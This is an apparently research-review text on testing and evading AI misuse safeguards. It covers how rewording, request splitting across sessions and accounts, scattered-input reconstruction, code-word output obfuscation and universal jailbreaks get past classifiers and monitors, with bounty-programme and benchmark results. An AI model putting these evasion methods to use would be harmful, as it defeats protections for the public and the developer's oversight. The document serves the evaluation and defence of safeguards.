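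Results from the same programme suggest that adding text works less well than rewording against an input classifier. Sharma and colleagues note that the successful reports did not include several well-known methods that work on models without classifiers and leave the harmful request in plain view. This makes sense, because a prefix or suffix leaves the listed question where the classifier can read it, while rewording can remove the words that give it away. But the automated search for prefixes that Zhu and colleagues tested got past Anthropic's newer classifiers almost every time.

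None of these studies measures the effect of translation or tense alone on a 2026 model, so a developer can't use them to determine which form of rewording is most dangerous today.

### Training on transformed requests

The obvious remedy for safeguards that fail on unfamiliar forms of a request is to train them on more forms. Pinneri and Louizos trained each classifier to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. When that score was the average across the paraphrases, the classifiers became consistent partly by rating everything closer to "safe", and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A target that was usually closer to the lower scores avoided this and reduced the average flip rate for all six classifiers, for example from 45% to 25% for the larger LLaMA Guard and from 35% to 7% for the smaller ShieldGemma.

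Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased their synthetic training examples, varied the accompanying developer instructions, applied known jailbreak techniques, and combined these changes. They also gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and had it write new attacks for training.

To test the resulting classifiers, they took ten questions about chemical weapons and altered them in many ways, discarding versions that got no harmful answer from the unprotected model. They then set apart 5,681 attempts whose alterations had not been used in training. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and under 5% succeeded once the classifiers were added.

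This comparison measures everything the classifiers contribute, because the system it starts from had none. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of transformed data in a separate experiment. They varied the number of transformations and found that classifiers generally became more robust as they added more, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Fine-tuning a model on successful attacks worked less well, because the improvement did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. Claude v1.3 had shown the same pattern in 2023. It refused every role-play that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but complied when they changed requests in other ways.

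In principle, classifiers also help with competing objectives. A classifier doesn't have to answer the user, so an instruction about how to reply doesn't conflict with its task. But the developer still has to trade helpfulness against safety when deciding how readily the classifier should block. The prototype that bounty participants faced would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later classifiers, which produced the 95% figure, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but they also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

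Wei and colleagues warned that a filter weaker than the model it guards would miss inputs that only the model can read. The later classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they protected, but still did well, though larger classifiers did better. Cunningham and colleagues have since added probes, very simple classifiers that take the guarded model's internal activations as input. In principle, a probe could detect a request that the model has decoded but a separate small classifier has not.

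### Changes nobody has yet written down

The classifiers weren't trained on the 5,681 held-out attempts, but someone on Anthropic's team or in the published literature had already thought of every alteration in them. Sharma and colleagues included some entirely novel jailbreaks and some aimed specifically at systems with classifiers, which makes the test harder than most. They also set the two blocking thresholds by searching for the values that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset, which may have included the held-out attempts. Two thresholds can't be fitted closely to thousands of attempts, so any effect on the result is probably small.

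Part of the success comes simply from the output classifier in this system reading only the assistant's reply (the one in Clymer and colleagues' example also reads the input). A strange question about Brindle may still get an ordinary recipe in return, and the classifier was trained on plenty of those. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out attempts were therefore not truly unfamiliar to it. The classifier did better on them than on the familiar ones, possibly because some of the new jailbreaks produced garbled replies that looked suspicious. Screening the reply protects against requests worded in ways nobody has imagined, as long as the reply itself looks normal.

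When the reply also changes form, the evidence is less encouraging. Pinneri and Louizos rewrote replies in four styles that their training had not covered, including legal prose and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains carry over. The results for the larger versions of two classifiers are mixed:

| Classifier | Original verdict | Flipped before training | Flipped after training |
|---|---|---|---|
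| LLaMA Guard | Clearly unsafe | 58.3% | 37.0% |
| LLaMA Guard | Ambiguous | 84.2% | 74.6% |
| LLaMA Guard | Clearly safe | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Granite Guardian | Clearly unsafe | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Granite Guardian | Ambiguous | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian | Clearly safe | 18.9% | 26.9% |

Training reduced the dangerous flips, from clearly unsafe to safe, but increased the less serious ones, which block harmless text. Before this training, unusual styles also confused the classifiers in a way that plain paraphrases had not. For Granite Guardian, 0.06% of clearly safe replies flipped under plain paraphrases and 18.9% flipped under the unusual styles.

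Cunningham and colleagues report that two classes of attack got past the earlier design in Anthropic's own later testing. In reconstruction attacks, the red teamer scatters pieces of one question through a longer harmless text and has the model reassemble it. This differs from splitting, in which the red teamer asks several questions. In output obfuscation, the model replies in terms that may make sense only to someone who has seen the input. For example, a reply that calls Brindle's sugar "sand" and its citric acid "frost" would look harmless to a classifier that reads only replies.

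Sharma and colleagues had already trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes, but red teamers got through with versions that the training did not cover.

Anthropic responded by replacing the input classifier with one that reads the input together with the reply as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious weakness if it got passing answers to more than five of eight requests. Red teamers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so an improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it is very few discoveries. A two-stage version that needs less compute had about the same rate in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme still broke it with automated tools and considerable effort.

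Training on transformed data thus seems to cover many more transformations than those on the developer's list, but not everything that determined people come up with. Measuring this gap requires inputs that are new to the safeguards, which rules out alterations the developer already has. Clymer and colleagues therefore forbid the developer to train on the red team's inputs, except through the routine patching that will continue after release. During the test, this patching runs daily and also after every three fulfilled requests. Any further training on these inputs could make the safeguards good at stopping the red team without making them better at stopping anyone else.

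## Splitting a request into parts

A red teamer who can't get the Brindle recipe with a single question may still get it by asking about one ingredient at a time and writing down the amounts. Each reply can be harmless by the company's own standards. Training the safeguards to recognise more wordings doesn't help much, because the questions aren't disguised.

### Three jobs

Splitting a request takes three steps: dividing it into smaller questions, having the protected model answer them, and assembling the answers into the requested information. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use a weak model to divide the request and assemble the answers, and a strong, protected model to answer the questions, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (first released in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*). Only the answering has to involve the model under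 test. A red teamer can do the other two steps herself or use a model without safeguards.

An attempt counts as splitting if no single reply would fulfil the request and the pieces are assembled outside the protected model. A long conversation that leads up to one request therefore isn't splitting. The red teamer might spend twenty messages on ginger, brewing and the company's history before she asks for the recipe, but the last reply still has to contain the recipe, so an output classifier can block it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It also excludes attacks that scatter the pieces of one question through a single input, since the model still has to produce the forbidden answer.

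Other cases are less clear. If the red teamer puts six numbered questions into one message, she has only reworded the request, because the reply contains the full recipe. If she collects the six amounts in separate conversations and then pastes them into a seventh so the assistant can write out the method, the first six are splitting, but the seventh gives the classifier everything at once. People can also split a request without planning to, for example when the assistant gives three amounts, declines to go on, and supplies a fourth the next day.

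Even a request for a single number can be split into yes-or-no questions. An assistant that won't give the amount of ginger extract might still say whether it is more than 5 ml, and then whether it is more than 3 ml.

A test that sends requests exactly as written can't include any of this, and a test that grades each reply separately would miss it.

### Harmless replies that add up

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time checks whether that exchange gives away the recipe. An exchange about sugar does not, and a customer with diabetes has a good reason to ask about it. The exchanges about the acid, the ginger and the rest do not give it away either. The classifier can therefore judge all six exchanges correctly and still let a user collect the whole recipe.

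Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" succeeds if the model produces one output from a forbidden set, while an "inferential adversary" succeeds by using any outputs, forbidden or not, to become more confident of the right answer. Refusal training and most classifiers defend against the security adversary.

To measure what an inferential adversary gains, they compare the probability she gives to the correct answer before and after the exchanges:

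leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) ÷ p(before) )

The logarithm measures the relative growth in her confidence. On its own, it would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold, although only the first leaves her knowing the answer. Multiplying the base-2 logarithm by the final probability gives 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 bits for the second.

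Suppose a rival of the drinks company has narrowed the Brindle recipe down to eight equally likely candidates. A litre contains either 95 g or 105 g of sugar, 2 g or 3 g of citric acid, and 4 ml or 6 ml of ginger extract. Identifying the right candidate takes 3 bits of information, because log₂ 8 = 3, and three yes-or-no answers, one for each ingredient, can supply them. No single answer reveals the recipe, because it leaves four candidates. Two answers leave two candidates, and all three leave one.

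Each answer reduces the rival's uncertainty by one bit, but the leakage formula gives running totals of 0.25, 1 and 3 bits because it gives little weight to low confidence. A developer that tested each question on someone with no other answers would measure 0.25 bits every time, and might expect three questions to leak 0.75 bits, a quarter of the actual 3.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that if no exchange can leak more than ε on average, then k exchanges can leak at most kε, plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. That term is zero if the underlying fact fully determines each reply. The limit per exchange has to cover attackers who already know something. For a rival with two of the three answers, the last one raises the probability from 1/2 to 1 and leaks a full bit. The limit for the Brindle questions is therefore 1 bit per exchange, which correctly allows for 3 bits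 in all.

Privacy researchers faced the same problem earlier. Removing names from a dataset didn't make people anonymous, because a combination of ordinary details could still be unique to one person.

Glukhov and colleagues also compared splitting with PAIR, an automated search for a single jailbreak, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model attacked a larger one that had a filter on its inputs and outputs, and the researchers used only questions that the filter flagged. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, the average leakage on biology was 0.95 under splitting and 0.43 under PAIR. With Llama 8B, the averages were 0.59 and 0.28. Splitting also leaked more on chemistry, but with Mistral the difference could easily have been due to chance. An attack usually took six exchanges. Splitting set off the filter at most 0.34 times per attack on average, compared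 with up to 2.07 times for PAIR.

### Subtracting what the user could do anyway

Dividing a request and assembling the answers both take knowledge. Someone who has worked in a drinks factory knows that a soft drink needs an acid, asks about it, and notices if a reply gives the amount per bottle instead of per litre. If that person submits a perfect recipe, it isn't obvious how much of it came from the protected model. The evaluator therefore needs a baseline, which is the score the same kind of person gets with the same time and tools but without that model.

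Suppose a novice with a weak, unprotected model works out the water and the sugar, and scores 2 out of 6. Another novice with the same model also splits the request into separate questions for the Brindle assistant and scores 5, so the assistant has added 3 points. An expert who scores 5 alone and 6 with the assistant gains only 1 point, although her recipe is better than the novice's.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this design in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They note that an attacker who can already produce the harmful output could "misuse" any model, for instance by having it copy the text. A test of misuse is therefore informative only if the attacker's own ability is limited, so they used a weak model as the attacker. It handled the easy, harmful part of each task, while a strong model with refusal training handled the difficult, harmless part.

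The study used two baselines. In one, each model attempted the task alone in a single step. In the other, a single model did all three jobs, to test whether any improvement came from the strong model or just from working in steps. One set of 300 tasks asked for computer code with a deliberate security flaw. Under either baseline, Claude 3 Opus completed none of them and Llama 2 70B completed at most 3.3%. Together, the two models completed 42.7%. Mixtral 8x7B, a weak model that could already do some of the work, gained much less from Claude's help, going from 25.3% alone to 31.3%. GPT-4 graded the code, and all of these models are now long out of date, so the percentages matter less than the method.

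Brown and colleagues turned the method into a formula. For a set of tasks T, the uplift is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share the weak model completes when asked directly.

Under the safety case's scoring rule, submissions have to come from the assistant's replies, so nothing the weak model wrote can earn points. But the rule still gives points for information that the novice could have found elsewhere. If the assistant repeats the amounts of water and sugar that the novice already had, the submission still scores 5, and only the baseline shows that the gain was 3.

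### A benchmark of questions that models refuse

The formula works only on tasks that the weak model can't do alone and the strong model won't do when asked directly. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote thousands of multiple-choice biology questions and kept the 50 that weak models got wrong, protected models refused, and strong models without much safety training agreed on. They allowed each attack twelve calls to the strong model per question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, split the questions and combined the answers. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly when the attacker asked directly, used the most successful of four jailbreak methods, or used the paper's improved form of splitting.

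| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

The test had only 50 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. Splitting clearly beat the jailbreaks on GPT-5 and o3, and did about as well as they did on GPT-4o and the two Claude models. It did somewhat worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly.

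Brown and colleagues confirmed this pattern on an older set of questions that protected models hardly ever refuse, where splitting gave worse results than asking directly. Dividing a question loses some of its context, and the weak model can make mistakes when combining the answers, so a red teamer has no reason to split a request that the strong model will answer whole. The result also means that the advantage of splitting comes from answers the strong model would otherwise have withheld, not just from making the models do more work.

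They criticise the experiment by Glukhov and colleagues on these grounds because it used that older set. The criticism seems only partly fair, because the experiment had a filter in front of the model and the researchers picked questions that the filter flagged. Asking directly wouldn't have worked well there either.

#### How large the gain is

GPT-5 added about 20 points to the 28% to 33% that Qwen2.5-7B scored when it did all three jobs itself. Guessing among four options would score 25%. The gain from splitting appears larger in GPT-5's scores, at 49 points, because the comparison is with a model that refuses nearly everything, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

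The baseline matters even more with stronger open models. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with split answers from GPT-5, while Llama 3.1 405B went from 34% to 71%. Brown and colleagues note, however, that Llama's low starting score was partly due to refusals. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals with a modest amount of extra training, so some of Llama's 37-point gain probably reflects a badly chosen baseline rather than knowledge from GPT-5.

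The score also depends on who or what divides the request. Training the small model further in dividing questions raised the result on o3 from 52.0% to 68.8%, and on GPT-5 from 45.3% to 50.6%. The trained version did no better than the original when a weak model answered the parts, so the training had improved the questions without adding to the small model's knowledge of biology. A test that gives red teamers little time to learn how to divide requests could therefore understate what a practised misuser would get.

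Many of the parts were not harmless enough for the models to answer. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, far more than the shares of whole questions they answered. Under the any-input rule, a red teamer could reword or jailbreak the parts that the model refused. Brown and colleagues tried this with a small open model and an easier set of 126 questions, and the success rate rose from 84% to 87%. They expect the added jailbreaks to make the attack easier to detect.

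The benchmark has limits besides its size. All the strong models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions are multiple choice, so answering them didn't require writing out a procedure. The researchers also treated agreement among strong models as proof that an answer was correct. The gains were smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

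### Six hundred harmful aims

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models give more useful answers to the parts. They collected 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of twelve domains, from bioterrorism to cheating in exams. One open model without refusal training split every aim into five questions and later combined the answers. The researchers changed only the model that answered the questions, comparing eight models from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2.

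Four language models each compared two assembled texts for every aim, without being told which models had supplied the answers, and chose the one that would be of more practical help. A model won if at least three judges chose its text. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to beat smaller ones.

Of the eight models' 24,000 answers to the parts, 89.7% contained no refusal. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the parts outright, but in another 19.2% it expressed reluctance and still gave relevant information. A count of refusals would miss such leaks. For example, the Brindle assistant might decline to give the recipe but then mention that drinks of this type contain about 10% sugar.

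These rates are much higher than the 48.3% of parts that GPT-5 answered in Brown and colleagues' tests. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference, since Brown and colleagues kept only questions that protected models refuse.

Liao and colleagues have a theoretical argument for why larger models should be riskier. Let R be the probability that k assembled answers from the model amount to something harmful, and R* the same probability if the answers had come from an ideal model that had learned its training data perfectly. Let Δ be the model's average excess loss per answer, meaning how much worse it predicts answers than the ideal model would. Then

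|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

Larger models have a smaller Δ, so their risk should be closer to the ideal model's risk, R*. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of something harmful, R* is above zero and a good enough model's risk will come close to it.

The inequality is correct but weak for answers of realistic length. Suppose the excess loss is only 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word) and an answer has 100 tokens. Then Δ is 1, and with five answers the bound is about 1.6. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out.

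A more serious problem is that the experiment has no baseline. Liao and colleagues didn't test what the assembling model writes without anyone's answers, or what the answering models say when asked directly. They told the assembling model to use only the answers it received, but no result shows how closely it did so. They also scored each text separately on a scale from 0 to 1, and even the texts built from Qwen3-0.6B's answers averaged 0.85, against 0.98 for GPT-5.2. If one of the smallest language models in common use scores 0.85, either the aims needed little expertise or the judges rewarded text that merely sounded specific.

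When the judges compared GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-32B, at least three of the four picked the same winner for 80.8% of the aims, but all four did so for only 20.5%. The study is reasonable evidence that larger models give fuller answers to harmless-looking questions, but it doesn't show how much a misuser would gain from asking a protected model those questions.

### Refusing the parts or watching the user

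Most people who ask about sugar or citric acid have no interest in copying Brindle, and they would lose a useful assistant if a developer tried to stop splitting by refusing the individual parts of a request.

Glukhov and colleagues quantify this trade-off with a simple defence, in which the model returns its real reply with a fixed probability and otherwise returns nothing. Suppose the drinks company wants to keep the average leak over three exchanges below 1 bit. Each exchange may then leak a third of a bit on average. A direct question that got the whole recipe would leak 3 bits, so the assistant may reply only one time in nine, even to the customer with diabetes.

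A cleverer defence could do better, but they prove a limit for every defence that caps how much each exchange leaks. Under any such defence, ordinary users can learn a lot only if their questions have little to do with the forbidden answer, or if the replies steer attackers towards a harmless conclusion. In much of biology and chemistry, legitimate work overlaps heavily with the forbidden answers, so the objection to refusing the parts is strong.

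Splitting a request is less effective against monitoring. A developer can answer each harmless question and still notice that one account has asked about all six ingredients in a week. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every step of recruitment. Asking for help with a cover letter is ordinary, and the fraud becomes visible only across many requests.

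#### What a monitor has to find

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives what it calls a naive statement of the monitor's task, which is to block a message once some subset of the messages so far adds up to a harmful aim. This is difficult because nobody can list all the harmful aims in advance. A hundred messages also have more than 10³⁰ subsets, so a practical monitor has to choose which messages to read together.

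The monitor also has to choose them early. If it recognises the pattern after the fourth Brindle answer, the red teamer keeps four of the six points, which is already above Anthropic's pass mark of one half. Monitors have a better chance with agents, which act as well as answer questions. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, an agent working through a split task typically does some smaller harm, such as gaining access to someone's credentials, several steps before the last part arrives.

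#### Measured detection and false alarms

Brown and colleagues first tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier that reads one message at a time. They report the area under the curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

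Reading a user's most recent messages together works if many of them are harmful, but an attacker can send enough ordinary questions that the revealing messages are no longer among the most recent. Brown and colleagues therefore had the monitor keep the 30 most suspicious messages from each user's whole history. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, then judged them as a group and scored 0.86, compared with 0.71 when it judged single messages.

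This still produced many false alarms. The table shows the share of flags that were correct when the researchers set each detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Share of harmful messages | One message at a time | 30 most suspicious messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Keeping the suspicious messages makes the monitor much less sensitive to dilution, but more than four flags in five were wrong. That figure is the share of flags that were wrong, although the paper calls it a false-positive rate, which normally means the share of innocent users who get flagged. The comparison was also hard because the harmless messages came from questions about similar biology. Attackers would presumably be easier to tell apart from users asking about unrelated topics.

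Liao and colleagues tested a method in which a small model searches a bank of earlier messages for any that seem to serve the same aim as a new message, even if they are about different things. A second model reads the new message with the ones found and decides whether the aim is harmful. The combination that was best at catching harm used Llama-3.1-8B as the second model. With one earlier message, it caught 49.5% of the messages that belonged to harmful aims. With five, it caught 76.5%, and 91.2% of its flags were correct. When the researchers supplied five messages that certainly shared the aim, it caught 77.5%, so a better search would have helped little. Most of the remaining misses occurred because the second model judged the aim harmless even when given related messages.

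The search was less accurate when the bank contained messages on similar subjects but with different aims. In a bank of 50,000 messages from real users, its top result shared the new message's aim 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when the researchers added five such messages for each search. When they also added further competing aims, the figure across the five search models they tried was only 51% to 62% for harmful aims, but stayed at 88% or above for harmless ones. In the Brindle case, the similar messages would come from home brewers who ask about ginger and citric acid for their own drinks.

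*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports worse results. Monitors that reread the conversation after every message caught 12.1% of successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of clean conversations.

These rates aren't comparable, because the attacks, the harmless messages and the share of harmful cases all differ. In real use, the share of harmful cases would be much lower than in any of the tests. Suppose a monitor catches three-quarters of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, the monitor will flag 75 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people among a million accounts.

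A developer couldn't reasonably ban everyone on that list, but a person or a stronger model could review the flagged accounts. A wrong flag would then waste some reviewing time, but the user would still get the answer that a wrong refusal would have denied her. Liao and colleagues likewise present their method as a way to decide which cases deserve attention, not as a complete defence. They add that it requires the developer to store and search people's past conversations, which raises consent and privacy problems that refusing a single message does not.

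### Parts spread over accounts and providers

A monitor that follows each account depends on the user staying with one account. Brown and colleagues make this assumption and discuss what happens if it fails. A red teamer with six accounts can ask about one Brindle ingredient on each, so that each account's history looks harmless. She has to create the accounts and perhaps find several ways to pay, and switching between them may itself look unusual. Brown and colleagues argue that following accounts is still worthwhile, citing an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The attackers had split their intrusions into plausible requests, and Anthropic identified and banned the accounts.

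A search by purpose could in principle cover all of a provider's accounts at once and bring the six questions back together. But it would also group questions from strangers, because six customers who each ask about one ingredient look much the same as one person with six accounts. The developer would have to decide whether to treat them as a group. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may escape the search by spreading the parts over several accounts, and that the search may block innocent users by combining unrelated messages.

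If someone sends the parts to different companies, no company has all of them, so neither kind of monitor can work unless the companies share records. None of these studies measures detection in that case. Splitting a request across companies hardly matters for Brindle, because only one assistant has the recipe, but it matters more for ordinary science, where several companies' models can answer the same harmless questions.

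This also complicates the baseline. Suppose two companies' assistants both know the Brindle recipe, and a novice can get 5 of 6 from either by splitting. If the first company lets its baseline group use the second company's assistant, the group also scores 5, and the measured gain is zero. The second company gets the same result if it tests the same way. Each can truthfully report that its own assistant adds nothing, although a novice with neither would score 2. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their tests whenever new models appear, since each release creates new combinations. The repeated tests would need one baseline with the other companies' models, to measure what a single company's release changes, and one without them, to measure what all the models together make possible.

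## Requiring one method that works on every request

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that let red teamers word their inputs more or less as they like, but the full reward goes only to someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every request on a list. Suppose the drinks company sells ten drinks and its list asks for the recipe of each. A red teamer gets the Brindle recipe by splitting the request, the next by translating the question, and the other eight by other means. She now has every recipe the company wanted to protect, but most of these programmes would not pay her the full reward.

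### Two definitions of a universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a function that turns a question into a new input, which the model must answer as it would for someone with unrestricted access. The function must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. For the drinks company, it could be a page of text with a gap for the name of the drink. Writing the page might take weeks, but getting each further recipe would then take only as long as typing a name.

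Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and obtains highly detailed, specific information. This definition doesn't require automation, so a red teamer who tells the assistant a different story about each drink, and spends an hour adjusting each story, could meet it. She wouldn't meet the safety case's definition, because an hour of skilled adjustment isn't trivial.

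The evasion-cost curve for an automatic function stays at zero while the red teamer searches and then jumps to ten requests, whereas the curve for an approach that needs adjusting rises by one request an hour.

The definitions also differ on which requests a universal jailbreak must work on, and how many. Clymer and colleagues specify neither a domain nor a share of requests. Sharma and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on the vast majority of requests within one domain, although according to Anthropic's web post about their research (2025), a method counted in the company's first programme only if it worked on all ten requests. A jailbreak that is universal within one domain may fail in another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found universal jailbreaks for two models and counted how many of five misuse domains each jailbreak covered.

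### Why developers ask for one

Sharma and colleagues base this requirement on what a non-expert would need. Someone without training can't check a scientific claim, so the answers have to be reliably correct. A complex process has many steps, so the model has to help with nearly all of them. The help also has to be specific, because general knowledge is available elsewhere. A universal jailbreak provides all of this and in effect removes the model's safeguards.

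They illustrate the point with a simple model of a process with N steps. Their most successful red teamer got detailed answers to six of ten requests, so they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. They conclude that the safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude when a process has many steps. For example, if partial answers were worthless, the chance of getting detailed help on all twenty steps of a process would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

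Sharma and colleagues call this model illustrative, and the 60% is its weak point. The model gives an attacker one attempt at each step, with a fixed chance of success, but an attacker who fails can try again with another method. The 60% comes from one person who managed six of ten, and who would probably have managed more with more time.

A stronger reason to worry about universal jailbreaks is that people can share them. Using one takes almost no skill, even if finding it takes great skill, so a single forum post could give every novice actor the same access. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example figures. After a universal jailbreak appeared, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because even a novice with the model's full help needs time to make progress. The developer in the simulation responded within one month, but Clymer and colleagues concede that this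 would be too slow if misusers could cause large-scale harm within days.

Fast patching makes a universal jailbreak less useful. If the developer retrains its safeguards every day, a misuser may get only a few answers before the method stops working. Without patching during the test, a red teamer could use the same method to get every request on the list fulfilled in an afternoon, so Clymer and colleagues also patch after every few fulfilled requests. Under that rule, a red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak may soon need another method.

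### What "none found" leaves open

Let F be the hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak, and let cᵢ be the hours it takes to fulfil request i by whatever method works on it. A misuser who needs n answers can take the cheaper route, so the cost is

min(F, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

A programme that finds no universal jailbreak provides evidence that F is large, but it doesn't bound the other term. If each of the ten recipes can be obtained in three hours using a different trick, a misuser can have them all in 30 hours, even if 3,000 hours of searching have produced no universal method. The evasion-cost curve avoids this problem because it counts every fulfilled request, however the red teamer obtained it.

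The programmer Simon Willison raised a similar objection on his weblog in February 2025. He was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, and thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps.

The objection matters less if some requests resist every method. Someone trying to misuse the model who can obtain nine steps of a ten-step process may still fail, unless they can find the tenth elsewhere. Anthropic's programmes provide some evidence on whether such requests exist.

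### Anthropic's first programme

Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants for its first programme on these classifiers. About 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 inputs and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. From usage logs and a survey, Sharma and colleagues estimated a mean total effort of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe it as over 3,000 hours.

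Participants knew how the system was built and could use any technique. Rewards rose with the number of requests answered, so partial success earned money. None of the 113 reports showed the protected model answering all ten requests with half the unprotected model's detail, and none showed it answering more than five with a similar level of detail.

Because people can combine methods, Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports. No participant got the model to answer more than six requests at the similar level of detail, even with several methods. This is better evidence of what a determined individual can do than the absence of a universal jailbreak.

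The results for single requests are less reassuring. If half marks count as success, red teamers got an answer to the hardest request in four reports and to the easiest in more than 30. The red team as a whole therefore got answers to all ten requests at that standard, despite the finding of "no universal jailbreak". A misuser working alone wouldn't have had all those reports, and many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

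One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply, and didn't count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a test of the whole product would have to count it, since a software fault helps someone misusing the model as much as a weak classifier does.

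Finding no discovery in 3,000 hours is limited evidence even about F. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, finding none in H hours rules out only rates above about 3/H, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 hours, that limit is one discovery per 1,000 hours, and a large group of users could put in 1,000 hours in a few days.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions.

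Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, which needed substantial changes for some questions and included parts of the answer in the input for the last question. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal method. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, says in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that they used multiple individual jailbreaks.

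The first person to pass all eight levels was one of those two, and did so before anyone had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had offered $10,000 for passing the levels by any means and $20,000 for doing so with a universal method. Without the smaller prize, it might have learned less about the approach that succeeded first.

Two features made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Participants had an automated grader that told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have patched them.

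Differences between the classifiers probably also contributed to the two tests' different outcomes. The demonstration covered the same subject as the later classifiers in the paper, which refused ordinary requests far less often than the first programme's prototype did. If the demonstration used those later classifiers, its participants faced a more permissive system.

### Classifiers that read the input and the reply together

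Further testing of the design with separate input and output classifiers exposed the attacks described earlier, in which people scatter a request through a harmless context or have the model disguise its reply. A test that fixes the wording could hardly include these inputs, because the arrangement of the text defeats the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the earlier design with an exchange classifier, which first checks the input alone, then checks the reply in batches together with the input. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to combine the pieces. A disguised reply is easier to spot next to the input that set up the disguise. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than the earlier design.

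A two-stage version reduced that overhead. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a larger one. The small classifier never refuses a request itself, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from it. The final production system uses a probe instead of the small classifier. In a month-long trial, it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four systems with bounty participants and eight requests. In the table, a method counts as serious if it passed the half mark on more than five requests.

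| System | Inputs | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 inputs | Methods that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | Not stated |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

For the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues state only that no method got it to answer all eight requests with detail similar to the unprotected model's. That standard is harder to meet than the half mark.

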